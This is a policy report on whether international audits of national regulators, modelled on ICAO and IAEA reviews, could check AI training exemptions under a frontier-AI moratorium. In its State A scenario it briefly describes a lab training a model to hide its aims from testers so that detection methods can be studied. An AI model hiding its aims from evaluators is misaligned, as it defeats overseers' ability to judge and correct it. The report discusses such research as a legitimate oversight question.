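# International audits of national regulators as a check on nationally granted AI training exemptions

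## Why would a state's AI training exemptions need an outside check?

A moratorium on frontier AI training is an agreement between states to halt the training of AI models above a stated threshold. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and training is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. No such agreement exists, though several research groups have drafted one. A halt without exceptions would also stop work that most governments want to continue, so a workable moratorium needs exemptions, which are official permissions for a particular training run, or a class of runs, that it would otherwise forbid.

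If each government has a national agency (an exemption authority) that decides on exemptions for its own developers, rival governments must either trust that agency or find a way to check it. One way is a regulator audit, in which an international body or foreign peers review how a national agency does its work. Such audits have existed in aviation, nuclear safety and financial crime for two decades or more.

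### What a moratorium would forbid, and what it would have to let through

Proposals for a halt usually set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", treats the total as a key determinant of what a model can do. The most detailed text is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

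That ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already over the ceiling by mid-2025. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy.

Exemptions are needed because a FLOP count doesn't distinguish between training runs by purpose. Safety research is the hardest case. Some of it involves training or retraining large models to study how they go wrong, and much of it would exceed the lower limit on further training even when the model already exists. Stopping this work would be self-defeating, because Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt only once the field has a years-long record of solving such problems. Medical and scientific models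 raise a different issue, because a system that predicts drug effects may need a great deal of computation and still be useless for anything else.

Runs near the threshold also require judgment. If a laboratory plans to stay just under the limit but a hardware fault forces it to repeat a week's work, someone has to decide whether the repeated week counts. The counting method is open to argument too. The draft treaty measures a run in two ways, which treat low-precision arithmetic differently, and uses the larger figure.

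In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body, not national governments, grants exemptions, which they call carveouts. The United States and China can each veto them. This addresses the trust problem by removing national discretion, but it also asks each government to let its main rival block research at home, and many may refuse. Governments would more easily accept leaving the decision to a national agency, but other countries would find that agency's decisions much harder to trust.

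### State A and State B

Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP. A laboratory in State A applies to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times the limit, and describes the work as safety research. It plans to train the model to hide its aims from testers, then try out methods for catching it, and it argues that small models do not show the behaviour clearly enough. State A's exemption authority agrees, on condition that the laboratory keeps the model on isolated machines, does not use it to build other models and deletes it after a year. The authority then announces the exemption in two sentences. State B's government suspects that the real aim is a stronger model.

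The suspicion is reasonable even if State A is honest. Both kinds of training run use chips to adjust a model's parameters against data, and a model large enough for the study is also large enough to sell or to help design its successor. The line between permitted and forbidden research is also unsettled. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how governments could police a ban on capabilities research, deliberately leaves that line undefined.

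State B could probably see the building. On 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware, the run would take about two months at full speed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of ways to enforce AI agreements, put the size at which satellites reliably pick out a data centre at roughly that number of chips. What State B could not see is the paperwork and what came of it:

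- the application, including what the laboratory told the authority about the model's size, data and purpose;
- the reasons for approval, such as whether any official asked if a smaller model would do;
- the conditions, which a two-sentence announcement can easily leave out;
- the enforcement of those conditions, that is, whether an inspector ever went to look at the isolated machines and what would happen if they turned out to be connected.

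Without an outside check, other states could not tell an honest exemption from a corrupt one, because both would be announced in the same way. Even if State A's officials were scrupulous, they could not prove it to State B. State B could accept the exemption, protest, or grant a matching one to a laboratory of its own. Matching is the easiest option, and after a few rounds the moratorium would forbid little, possibly without anyone having cheated.

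### Inspecting the run, reviewing the decision, auditing the agency

Most technical work on AI agreements concerns the training run itself. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and three include rerunning declared workloads, in which a verifier repeats part of the computation and compares the result with the laboratory's records. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further for runs that need approval. It would give the international body supervised access to all the training code and data, and would require an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, to approve the run in writing before it began.

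This kind of inspection could establish that State A's laboratory ran the code it declared, at the size it declared. It would not settle whether the run deserved an exemption, since a model built to study deception and a commercial model may share much of their code. It also would not reveal what the laboratory did with the finished model after the inspectors left. Inspection is also intrusive, because the inspectors read the code. The draft forbids them to take data or storage devices, but State A might still reasonably fear that State B had sent them to learn from the code.

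To review a single decision, outside reviewers would read the application, the reasons and the conditions, and judge whether the authority applied the agreed criteria. This most directly addresses State B's complaint, and it might not require any access to the data centre. But if the laboratory misdescribed its plans, the reviewers would be checking the logic of a decision based on false information. They would also learn nothing about the authority's other decisions, so a government could prepare one flawless file for them and approve its other exemptions without proper scrutiny. And the review needs a shared definition of safety research, which does not exist yet.

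A regulator audit examines the agency across all its decisions. Auditors would check whether the authority has the legal power to refuse, whether its staff can understand an application, and whether the ministry that wants the training run can overrule it. They would also check how many applications it has turned down and how often it verifies that its conditions are being met. If State A's authority had approved forty applications out of forty and visited no laboratory, an audit would reveal that, while a review of one file might not. Audits also put fewer commercial secrets at risk, because the foreign auditors deal with the national agency rather than with the laboratories. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that an international body certify national AI regulators, lists this among the advantages.

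Auditors cannot vouch for the particular run that worries State B, because they work from samples and usually arrive after the event. A competent agency can still make one bad decision under political pressure, or never hear of a run that the government has hidden from it. A regulator's good average performance is worth a lot in aviation, but it is less reassuring in AI training, where a single dishonest exemption might be the one that matters.

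Half of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include approval before training, but none of the policies compared is a check on the agency that grants it. This is because the comparison sets aside institutional design. Evidence on regulator audits therefore has to come from other fields.

### Three existing schemes, and what "teeth" means

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. It audits the national authorities that license pilots and certify airlines, and leaves the inspection of the airlines to those authorities.

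The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is best known for inspectors who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At a government's request, it also organises teams of foreign regulators to review how that country's own nuclear safety regulator works.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members review one another's laws and how well those laws work in practice. It also publishes a "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which banks and investors read.

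How much any such audit matters depends on whether a bad finding leads to a consequence that the audited state would give something up to avoid. A critical report that does the state no harm doesn't meet this condition. Nor does a penalty that State B already imposes on the audited state, State A, for other reasons, because State A would gain nothing by doing better in the audit.

The consequence of being caught may have to be large to deter a state from granting an improper exemption. Let g be what State A gains by letting a doubtful run through, p the chance that an audit exposes it, and L the loss that follows exposure. If State A weighs only these, it has a reason to refuse the run only when p × L exceeds g. If auditors catch one improper exemption in four, the loss has to be more than four times the gain. For a run that a government believes will decide a technological race, g could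 be very large, and it is hard to name a trade penalty that clearly exceeds it.

### The situation in December 2026

As of early December 2026 no states have agreed to a moratorium, and no country has an exemption authority because there is no ban to exempt anyone from. Calls for stronger measures have multiplied. More than sixty organisations and experts want an outright halt, according to the title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Governments have asked for less. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, the UN secretary-general,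 António Guterres, asked states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued there that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration signed by 18 heads of state and government. Losing market access would be a real penalty, but so far this is only a suggestion.

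So far, companies have decided on their own pauses. On 30 November Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, put off the main training of its next model from November to January. The same day OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's delay has a small exemption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and the company alone decides what counts as smaller-scale. Amodei also asked for a federal law that would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. Such a regulator might one day handle exemptions, but Congress would have to create it first.

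The US and China now have a dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements, which match closely except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to alert each other to incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

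After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent reported a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and described an agreement on minimum guardrails, but its publisher, BigGo Finance, is a news aggregator and a weak source for such a large claim. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, or a right for either side to examine what the other permits. State B would learn through an incident channel that something had gone wrong in State A's laboratory only if State A chose to use the channel.

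Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Access to chips would be an obvious reward for passing an audit, but it can work only if the United States is prepared to loosen its controls when the findings are good.

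The White House accord of 29 September is a domestic arrangement with six American companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to test those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the results. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), found no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called the pact "morally binding". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

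Companies will pay these auditors to examine them and report to their boards. The accord does not require government permission to train a model, so it creates no official decision that a foreign auditor could review.

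## How does ICAO audit national aviation regulators?

International flying depends on governments accepting permissions that other governments have granted. When a Kenyan airliner lands in Paris, French officials mostly trust that Kenya's aviation authority has licensed the pilots and certified the aircraft properly, so a careless regulator in one country can put passengers from others at risk. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, requires states to recognise one another's licences and certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

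ICAO audits national aviation regulators through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which covers, among other things, how they grant exemptions. No government wants its own airliners to crash, which gives aviation an advantage that a moratorium on AI training would lack.

### From a fixed round of audits to continuous monitoring

ICAO launched its audit programme in January 1999, after widespread concern that many states were supervising aviation poorly. The first audits were compulsory but covered only the three annexes to the Chicago Convention that set ICAO's technical standards for licensing personnel, operating aircraft and keeping aircraft airworthy. According to the reference article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, ICAO finished this first cycle by 2004, including return visits to check whether states had fixed the problems auditors found.

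In 2005 ICAO extended the audits to every annex that deals with safety. Over the next six years it carried out about 40 a year, and each member state had to host at least one by the end of 2010. Repeated full audits burdened the states and ICAO's budget, so ICAO switched to what it calls a continuous monitoring approach, which has been fully in force since January 2013. States now keep information about their oversight up to date on a restricted website, and ICAO uses it to decide which states to visit and what to examine.

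ICAO made its audit results public in stages. Olsen (2007) reported in *The Pace Quickens* that the heads of 153 national aviation authorities, meeting in Montreal, had decided to post audit results on ICAO's public website. According to ICAO's *Policy and Standardization*, ICAO has published unresolved significant safety concerns (SSCs), its most serious findings, since January 2014. Anyone can now look up a state's latest score in each technical area on ICAO's website and compare it with the world average, but the public viewer doesn't show the state's results on individual questions.

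### Before the visit

ICAO (2026) chooses which states to audit by weighing risk indicators, earlier results, past deferrals, the amount of aviation activity and the progress a state has made on known problems. It issues a plan of visits twice a year. Each state has signed a memorandum of understanding with ICAO that governs the audits. ICAO strongly urges states to accept the dates it proposes, but the memorandum lets them ask for a postponement, and many do.

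A state prepares for an audit by maintaining an up-to-date questionnaire about its aviation activities and an up-to-date checklist that compares its national rules with ICAO's standards. ICAO uses the state's submissions to decide how long the audit will last and the size and make-up of the team.

The state also assesses itself against ICAO's protocol questions, the standard questions that make up the audit. For each one, officials enter "satisfactory", "not satisfactory" or "not applicable", explain the answer and attach evidence, as ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) describes. This saves time and gives the auditors something to test. It also lets a government practise its answers. States know in advance the questions and the evidence ICAO expects for each, so a state that fails usually knew what the auditors would look for.

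### The questions and the eight critical elements

The 2024 edition has 851 protocol questions, according to ICAO's *USOAP Update* (2025). Airworthiness accounts for 198, aerodromes for 153, aircraft operations for 136, air navigation services for 128, personnel licensing for 100 and accident investigation for 84. Another 23 cover legislation and 13 cover the organisation of the authority. The remaining 16, which ICAO scores separately, concern state safety programmes, which are national plans for managing aviation risk.

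A state passes an audit question only if it shows evidence for every item on ICAO's list, so a procedure that is three-quarters complete fails. ICAO also marks some questions as priorities because failing them may mean that the state can't find or fix dangerous problems.

Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" that a state needs to oversee aviation. The first five concern what a state has set up, and the last three concern whether it uses it. The world scores below come from ICAO's summary of the programme in numbers.

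| Critical element | What the state has to show | World score 2014 | World score 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that creates a regulator and gives it powers | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed national rules that carry out ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | A working authority with clear responsibilities | 60.8% | 72.6% |
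| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Enough trained inspectors | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Handbooks, checklists and procedures for staff | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing, certification and approval | Proper checks before the regulator grants a permission | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continued inspection of those who hold permissions | 58.6% | 63.1% |
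| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action that gets known problems fixed | 55.1% | 57.1% |

States have improved most at hiring and training staff, and least at getting known problems fixed, where the world score rose by only two points in ten years. A ministry can pass a law or write a handbook on its own, but grounding an airline that breaks the rules means confronting the airline, and sometimes the minister who owns it. Aviation regulators still do worst at this part of the job after 25 years of audits. For an authority that grants AI training exemptions, the equivalent would be shutting down a laboratory's training run.

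### On site

A full audit usually takes about two weeks. ICAO's team was in China from 16 to 30 April 2024 and in Thailand from 27 August to 8 September 2025. Many of the auditors are national officials seconded to the programme by their governments for short periods. *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports that more than 110 auditors recently took a course on the newest questions. Much of the course covered how to tell whether officials apply a process or it exists only on paper.

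The team interviews officials and examines files. ICAO does not accept remote checks for questions that the team can settle only in person. Auditors also visit companies to see whether they have put the regulator's requirements into practice, although the regulator remains the subject of the audit. In a few cases ICAO carries out an audit from documents alone, as it did for Afghanistan in December 2019.

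Every question the state fails becomes a finding, and the state then has to write a corrective action plan that covers every missing item. It carries out the plan and uploads the evidence. ICAO can confirm some fixes from Montreal, mostly those that concern laws and procedures. For the rest, it sends a coordinated validation mission, a shorter visit to check whether the state has fixed what the audit found.

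A validation mission looks at the questions a state failed in its last audit. The team has much less reason to reopen the questions the state passed, so a state can raise its score by fixing those failures without anyone checking whether its old passes still hold. For example, a regulator that lost its legal department after the audit might not lose any points until the next full audit.

Between visits, ICAO can send a mandatory information request, which a state must answer. If the reply is late, incomplete or unclear, ICAO can record a finding without visiting the state. A board chaired by the secretary general handles states that have serious safety or security concerns, refuse to take part in audits or fail to carry out their plans. ICAO reported that it had referred 17 states to the board by early 2015.

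### Significant safety concerns

ICAO raises a significant safety concern (SSC) when a state lets an approval holder keep using the approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO can find the problem through an audit, a validation mission or an information request. It gives the full technical details to the state's regulator and to every other member state, so that other governments can take whatever action they think necessary. Some have restricted flights. The state promises to report regularly on its progress, and ICAO sends a validation mission once the information it has suggests that the state has resolved the problem.

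An SSC does not establish that any particular airline is unsafe, and ICAO refers travellers to national authorities' advisories instead. Even so, an SSC is the part of the programme closest to what State B would want to know, because it arises from particular permissions that a government should have withdrawn or never granted. It is also separate from the average, which can hide a lot.

### How the score works

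The effective implementation (EI) score is a simple percentage:

EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 600 questions apply to a state and it answers 420 of them satisfactorily, its score is 420 ÷ 600, or 70%. ICAO's annual safety report, published in July 2026, put the world average for 2025 at 69%. In 2024, 86 states scored 75% or more. Europe has set itself targets of 75% by 2024 and 85% by 2026 (ICAO, 2025).

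Every question has the same weight. With 600 applicable questions, failing one more lowers the score by 1 ÷ 600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A regulator that got everything else right but had no policy for granting exemptions would score 99.8%. Its score would rank among the world's best, and nobody could identify the failure from the total.

A single failure shows up somewhat more clearly in the scores by area. Legislation has only 23 questions, so one failure lowers that area's score by about 4.3 points. But a reader who sees 95.7% for legislation can't tell which question the state failed. It could be, for example, the one on exemptions or the one on making regulations available to the public.

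Equal weighting also lets the areas with many questions dominate. Airworthiness accounts for nearly a quarter of the questions that count towards the main score, while legislation and the organisation of the authority together account for about 4%. A state with excellent aircraft engineers would score well even if its regulator took orders from the transport minister. This is defensible for aviation, where much of the work is in airworthiness, but an exemption authority's power to refuse would matter more than almost anything else, and an equal-weight average would barely reflect it.

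### What ICAO asks about exemptions

ICAO has two protocol questions on the subject. Question 1.027 asks whether the state's legislation provides for granting exemptions, and question 1.028 asks whether the state has a policy and procedures for doing so. Both are priority questions in a checklist published by ICAO that sets its own questions beside those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs separate assessments of foreign regulators. The combined guidance tells an assessor to verify four things:

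- the law allows exemptions;
- the authority has criteria for carrying out and reviewing risk assessments before it grants one;
- the authority attaches limits or conditions where they apply;
- the authority records its exemptions and publishes them.

This list is sensible, and State A's two-sentence announcement would probably have fallen short on the last item if its authority had not disclosed the conditions. But the questions concern procedure and do not cover how many applications the authority has refused or whether the risk assessment behind a given exemption was sound. An authority with clear criteria and a public register could approve every application and still pass both questions.

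Other questions in the same checklist fill part of the gap. They cover whether the authority can suspend or revoke what it has granted, and whether the law sets penalties large enough to deter. The FAA's part of the checklist includes a question about whether several government bodies have overlapping responsibilities, and a request for a summary of enforcement in the past twelve months. That summary is the closest the checklist comes to a count of decisions, and under the guidance a brief one is satisfactory.

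Some states fail even the procedural test. One of the most common findings ICAO lists on aerodromes in the Asia-Pacific region is that the authority has no policy for accepting non-compliance with its own requirements, including a way to assess the risk and give notice. An airport whose runway strip is too narrow may operate for years on an official's informal agreement, with no written record that an auditor or a pilot could read.

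In 2021, when many airlines were flying much reduced schedules, ICAO and its members used a stronger arrangement for "targeted exemptions", which let operators depart from rules on, for example, how recently they had flown a route or into an aerodrome. According to instructions published by Nepal's aviation authority (CAA Nepal, 2021), the state granting an exemption had to send it to ICAO for publication, as far in advance as practicable, with a clear reason. The instructions also required the state to name a contact whom ICAO or any other state could ask about the risk assessment and the safeguards, and a named person at the airline to accept the conditions. A foreign government could therefore question a single exemption directly, without waiting years for an audit. The arrangement worked among regulators who had no reason to think the exemptions were a cover for something else.

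### The duty to notify differences

An exemption releases one operator or a group of operators from a national rule. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention covers cases where the national rule itself departs from ICAO's standard. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or that chooses a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. ICAO's Council must then tell all other states.

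Article 38 of the Chicago Convention lets a state opt out of a standard without anyone's consent, provided it does so openly. This depends on states reporting their differences, so assessors use protocol question 1.025 to check whether the state has procedures for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. In the combined checklist, an assessor asks the state to describe how it compares its rules with ICAO's. A related question covers states that have copied another country's regulations, which may go out of date if ICAO amends an annex and nobody in the copying state notices. States file their differences in an electronic system, and the programme's analysts look for patterns in them.

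An auditor who asks about the procedure may still miss a difference between national rules and ICAO's standards that the state has decided not to mention. The state fills in a checklist comparing the two, which gives the auditor a starting point for finding such differences. But a team with two weeks and hundreds of questions has little time to look further.

A moratorium could use both ideas, but they would not be equally important. If State A notified the others that it counts training computation in its own way, they would know this and could object. But they could not learn from the notice whether State A's authority then lets one laboratory run fifty times over the limit.

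### Coverage, output and the case of Nigeria

ICAO reports that by 1 January 2025 it had carried out audit activities in 187 states. These states make up 97% of its members and are responsible for overseeing 99% of international air traffic. Few international inspection schemes reach so many governments or have persuaded so many rival states to host foreign officials.

ICAO carries out far fewer audit activities each year than its coverage implies. It counts 20 activities and seven postponements for 2025, though its activity plan lists 21 activities: 15 audits, four validation missions and two off-site validations. It also counts 2,862 findings and 985 closed findings for the year, or nearly three new findings for each one closed, though the closed findings may date from earlier years. States requested all seven postponements. By mid-January 2026, five states had postponed audits due that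 year, including Bahrain, which had already postponed its audit from 2025.

The 15 audits of 2025 include one of the European Union's aviation agency and two that covered only accident investigation, leaving 12 full audits of states. At that rate, ICAO would need about 16 years to audit each of its 193 members once.

The process worked roughly as intended in Nigeria. ICAO audited the country in August and September 2023 and gave it 70.12%, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). If nearly all of the 790 questions then in use applied to Nigeria, it failed more than 200. The Nigerian Civil Aviation Authority looked for the causes and wrote corrective action plans, which ICAO accepted. It then bought software to automate pilot licensing and sent more than 100 flight operations and airworthiness inspectors to train in Italy and Dubai. Some went on to do supervised work under an agreement with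 Rwanda's regulator.

A validation team arrived in Abuja on 15 April 2026 for a mission of about a week. Its leader, Jerome Patoreaux, said it would collect and document evidence of progress on the plans, and warned officials not to be slow in producing it. The audit was by then more than two and a half years old. The regulator had been changing in that time, so other governments had to judge for themselves how much of its published score still applied. The improvements took real work, and most are in staff and systems, where audits are best at producing change. The visit could confirm that inspectors had their certificates, but it was not designed to test how they would behave if a politically connected airline broke the rules.

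### Does a high score mean fewer accidents?

High audit scores would mean little if high-scoring states had accidents as often as low-scoring ones. ICAO states that strong safety oversight helps prevent accidents, which is plausible, but its announcement of the 2026 safety report doesn't compare accident rates in the two groups. It reports the overall trends in scores and accidents together. In 2025 the average score rose, accidents fell from 95 to 85, and fatal accidents fell from 10 to 4. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. The audit programme's summary plots fatal accidents since 1999 alongside the programme's milestones, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and pilot training also improved over that period, so the chart can't show how much the audits contributed.

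Crashes are so rare that the claim is hard to test for any single state. At the 2025 rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, a state whose airlines make 200,000 departures a year would expect one fatal accident in about 45 years. If bad oversight tripled the risk, the state would expect one in about 15 years, but it would still have a 52% chance of getting through a decade without a fatal accident, compared with 80% for a state at the average rate.

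A study could get around this problem by pooling many states. Twenty such states would be expected to have about four fatal accidents in ten years at the average rate and about thirteen at triple the rate, a difference large enough to detect. But rich states can afford well-staffed regulators and new aircraft, so their audit scores and safety records would both be good even if the audits measured nothing useful. A fair comparison would have to match states by income, fleet age and terrain. It would also have to use each state's score at the time of the accident and account for ICAO choosing states for audit partly because they look risky.

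Counting all accidents gives more data, since they are about twenty times as common as fatal accidents. But the wider count includes events that have little to do with the regulator, such as a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence.

So the case for the score rests mainly on what it measures. A regulator without trained inspectors can't inspect anything, which is clearly bad even without statistical evidence. A low score is good evidence that a state lacks the means to oversee aviation, but a high score is weaker evidence that a state will use the means it has. This matters for AI training exemptions because an exemption authority in a rich country would almost certainly have the means.

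### How old are the results?

ICAO's published scores do not expire, and some are more than 15 years old. In April 2026, its Asia-Pacific office listed the latest aerodrome score of each state in the region, with the date of the visit that produced it. South Korea's 98.25% was from May 2008, and North Korea's 84.25% was from a visit that began the same month. Brunei's 80.17% was from early 2007, and Japan's 92.17% was from June 2010. Kiribati and Tuvalu had never had any audit activity.

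Thirty-six of the 39 states on the list had an aerodrome score, and 14 of those scores were more than ten years old. Six of the 16 states that scored 75% or above had results that old. Many of the inspectors ICAO interviewed in Seoul in 2008 have retired. The questionnaire has also changed, with 168 aerodrome questions in the 2017 edition, 143 in the 2020 edition and 153 in the 2024 edition. Afghanistan's score of 16.13% predates the Taliban's return to power in 2021.

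ICAO does eventually audit states again. Its plan for 2026 included audits of Mongolia, Brunei and South Korea, with South Korea's set for 2 to 15 December. But a gap of 18 years between audits is long even in aviation, where a regulator's competence changes slowly. The agency that State A sets up to grant AI training exemptions could lose its independence almost immediately if a new government replaced its director.

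Serkan Simitcioglu, who became ICAO's deputy director responsible for monitoring in February 2026, told its newsletter in July that there was a clear need to explore "time thresholds" for audit results past a certain age, but stressed that ICAO had taken no formal decision. A time limit would put pressure on states that have relied on an old result. It would also require ICAO to do more audits or leave many states without a score. At 12 full audits a year, ICAO could not meet a ten-year limit for every member.

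A study group on the programme's future was due to hold its meetings between September 2026 and May 2027. Its members come from 13 states, including the United States, Britain, Brazil and South Korea, and from three regional bodies. China and Russia are not among them. The members act in an independent capacity and advise ICAO's secretariat and Council. Their tasks include:

- moving the audits towards evidence of results, and away from the existence of documents;
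- reconsidering the rules and deadlines for corrective action plans;
- bringing in specialists, for example in law or dangerous goods;
- making the programme affordable and more useful to small states;
- coordinating it with ICAO's separate audits of aviation security.

Tighter deadlines for corrective action would address the weakest of the eight elements, but only if states face consequences for missing them. The published list of tasks does not include weighting some questions more heavily than others in the score.

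## How does the IAEA review national nuclear regulators?

The IAEA reviews nuclear regulators more gently than ICAO audits aviation authorities. Under its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), it sends a team only when a government asks for one, gives no score, and leaves the government to decide what to do about the findings. The programme began in 2006, and in late 2023 the agency expected to reach 150 IRRS missions by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*.

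In nuclear power, as in AI training but mostly not in aviation, governments often want the technology for strategic reasons, and the ministry that promotes it may also employ the people who regulate it. IAEA reviewers then have to judge whether the regulator could refuse its minister in practice. They made that judgement about Japan in 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident.

### Safety reviews and weapons inspections

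The IAEA's weapons inspections are called safeguards. Inspectors work under binding agreements and check a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium against what they find on site. The agency's board can report a state to the UN Security Council.

An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) team compares a country's safety law and its regulator's work with the IAEA's safety standards, which are meant to protect people from radiation. Unlike IAEA safeguards inspectors, the team doesn't look for hidden nuclear material, so a good IRRS report isn't evidence that a state has none. Likewise, a country that accounts for all its plutonium may still have a regulator that can't resist pressure from power companies.

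IAEA safeguards come closer to addressing State B's suspicion about State A's laboratory. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission would examine whether State A's exemption authority is competent and free to refuse exemptions.

### The invitation, the scope and the self-assessment

A government usually applies for a review mission two or three years in advance, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018). The agency may suggest that a state apply, but it can't send a team uninvited. Ideally a state hosts a mission every ten years and a follow-up two to four years after each one.

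The host country and the IAEA agree on the scope. A full mission has ten core modules. Four cover the legal framework, five cover the regulator's main jobs (granting permissions, assessing safety, inspecting, enforcing and writing rules), and one covers emergency planning. Reviewers and senior officials also discuss policy topics that the host mostly chooses.

The host state can ask to leave out particular agencies or types of facility. If the omissions are more than minor, the IAEA offers a limited-scope mission instead. The fact that a state has hosted a mission therefore doesn't show how much of its system the reviewers saw.

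Next, the regulator assesses itself using the IAEA's questions, a process that can take nine months or longer. Officials have to say whether rules exist and whether anyone applies them, and then write an action plan for the gaps they find. They send all this to the review team at least two months before the visit, with English translations of the relevant documents. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission, though only as a last resort. The reviewers start from the self-assessment, and their main task is to verify it, though they can depart from it where they see a reason to.

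The team usually has 12 to 21 members, most of them working regulators from other countries, and a senior foreign regulator leads it. The IAEA selects the members in consultation with the host country and tries to avoid conflicts of interest. Nobody from the host country may serve on the team.

### The visit

Missions last between nine and fifteen days. At the opening meeting, the team leader tells officials that the mission is not an inspection or audit. The reviewers then read documents, interview staff and watch the regulator at work. They might sit in on a safety committee or follow national inspectors round a power station, observing the inspectors rather than assessing the plant. They also ask the plant's managers about their dealings with the regulator, preferably without the regulator in the room, which gives the team one of its few chances to hear things the regulator would not volunteer.

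The reviewers meet every evening to compare notes, and the host's liaison officer attends. They sort their findings into three kinds:

- A **recommendation** means that arrangements to meet an IAEA safety requirement are missing, incomplete or poorly carried out. Every such failure that the team identifies must lead to one, in the form "the regulatory body should".
- A **suggestion** is an improvement that does not arise directly from a failure to meet a requirement. It takes the softer form "should consider".
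- A **good practice** is an arrangement better than those generally found elsewhere, which other regulators might copy.

Choosing between a recommendation and a suggestion is therefore close to choosing between fail and pass. The IAEA warns readers not to compare countries by their number of findings.

Before leaving, the team gives the host a preliminary report. Officials can correct factual errors, but the team has the final say on its conclusions. The team leader is also supposed to ensure that recommendations to a government are achievable. This makes sense when the recommendation is a new training programme, but it may discourage reviewers from telling a government to move its regulator out of a powerful ministry.

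### Who decides on publication and follow-up?

The IAEA aims to issue the final report within two months of receiving the host's comments. For 90 days, only the host can decide to circulate it beyond the team and the agency's staff. After that, the IAEA publishes it unless the host has asked it not to.

The host then updates its action plan. Under the guidelines, the decision to act on the findings "lies entirely" with the national authorities. A follow-up mission also needs an invitation. It is usually smaller, and it reviews the earlier findings and closes those the host has dealt with.

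### Results in the United States, Britain and Belgium

The United States hosted an IAEA review mission in 2010. It covered only operating power reactors because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had thought a full-scope mission too burdensome. According to the NRC's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (2024), 20 foreign and IAEA experts spent two weeks mostly at its headquarters and visited two power stations. They made two recommendations, both about how the agency documents and reviews its own management. The NRC completed the second in June 2018.

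The IAEA carried out a full-scope mission to Britain in October 2019, and a follow-up team of seven foreign regulators and three IAEA staff came in January 2024. The follow-up team closed 19 of the 24 recommendations and added four, leaving nine open, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. It found that some regulators' work had suffered because they could not recruit and keep enough specialists and inspectors, and it recommended pay reform where necessary. The UK government published the follow-up report and its response in October 2024, according to its *Nuclear and radiological safety* (2024).

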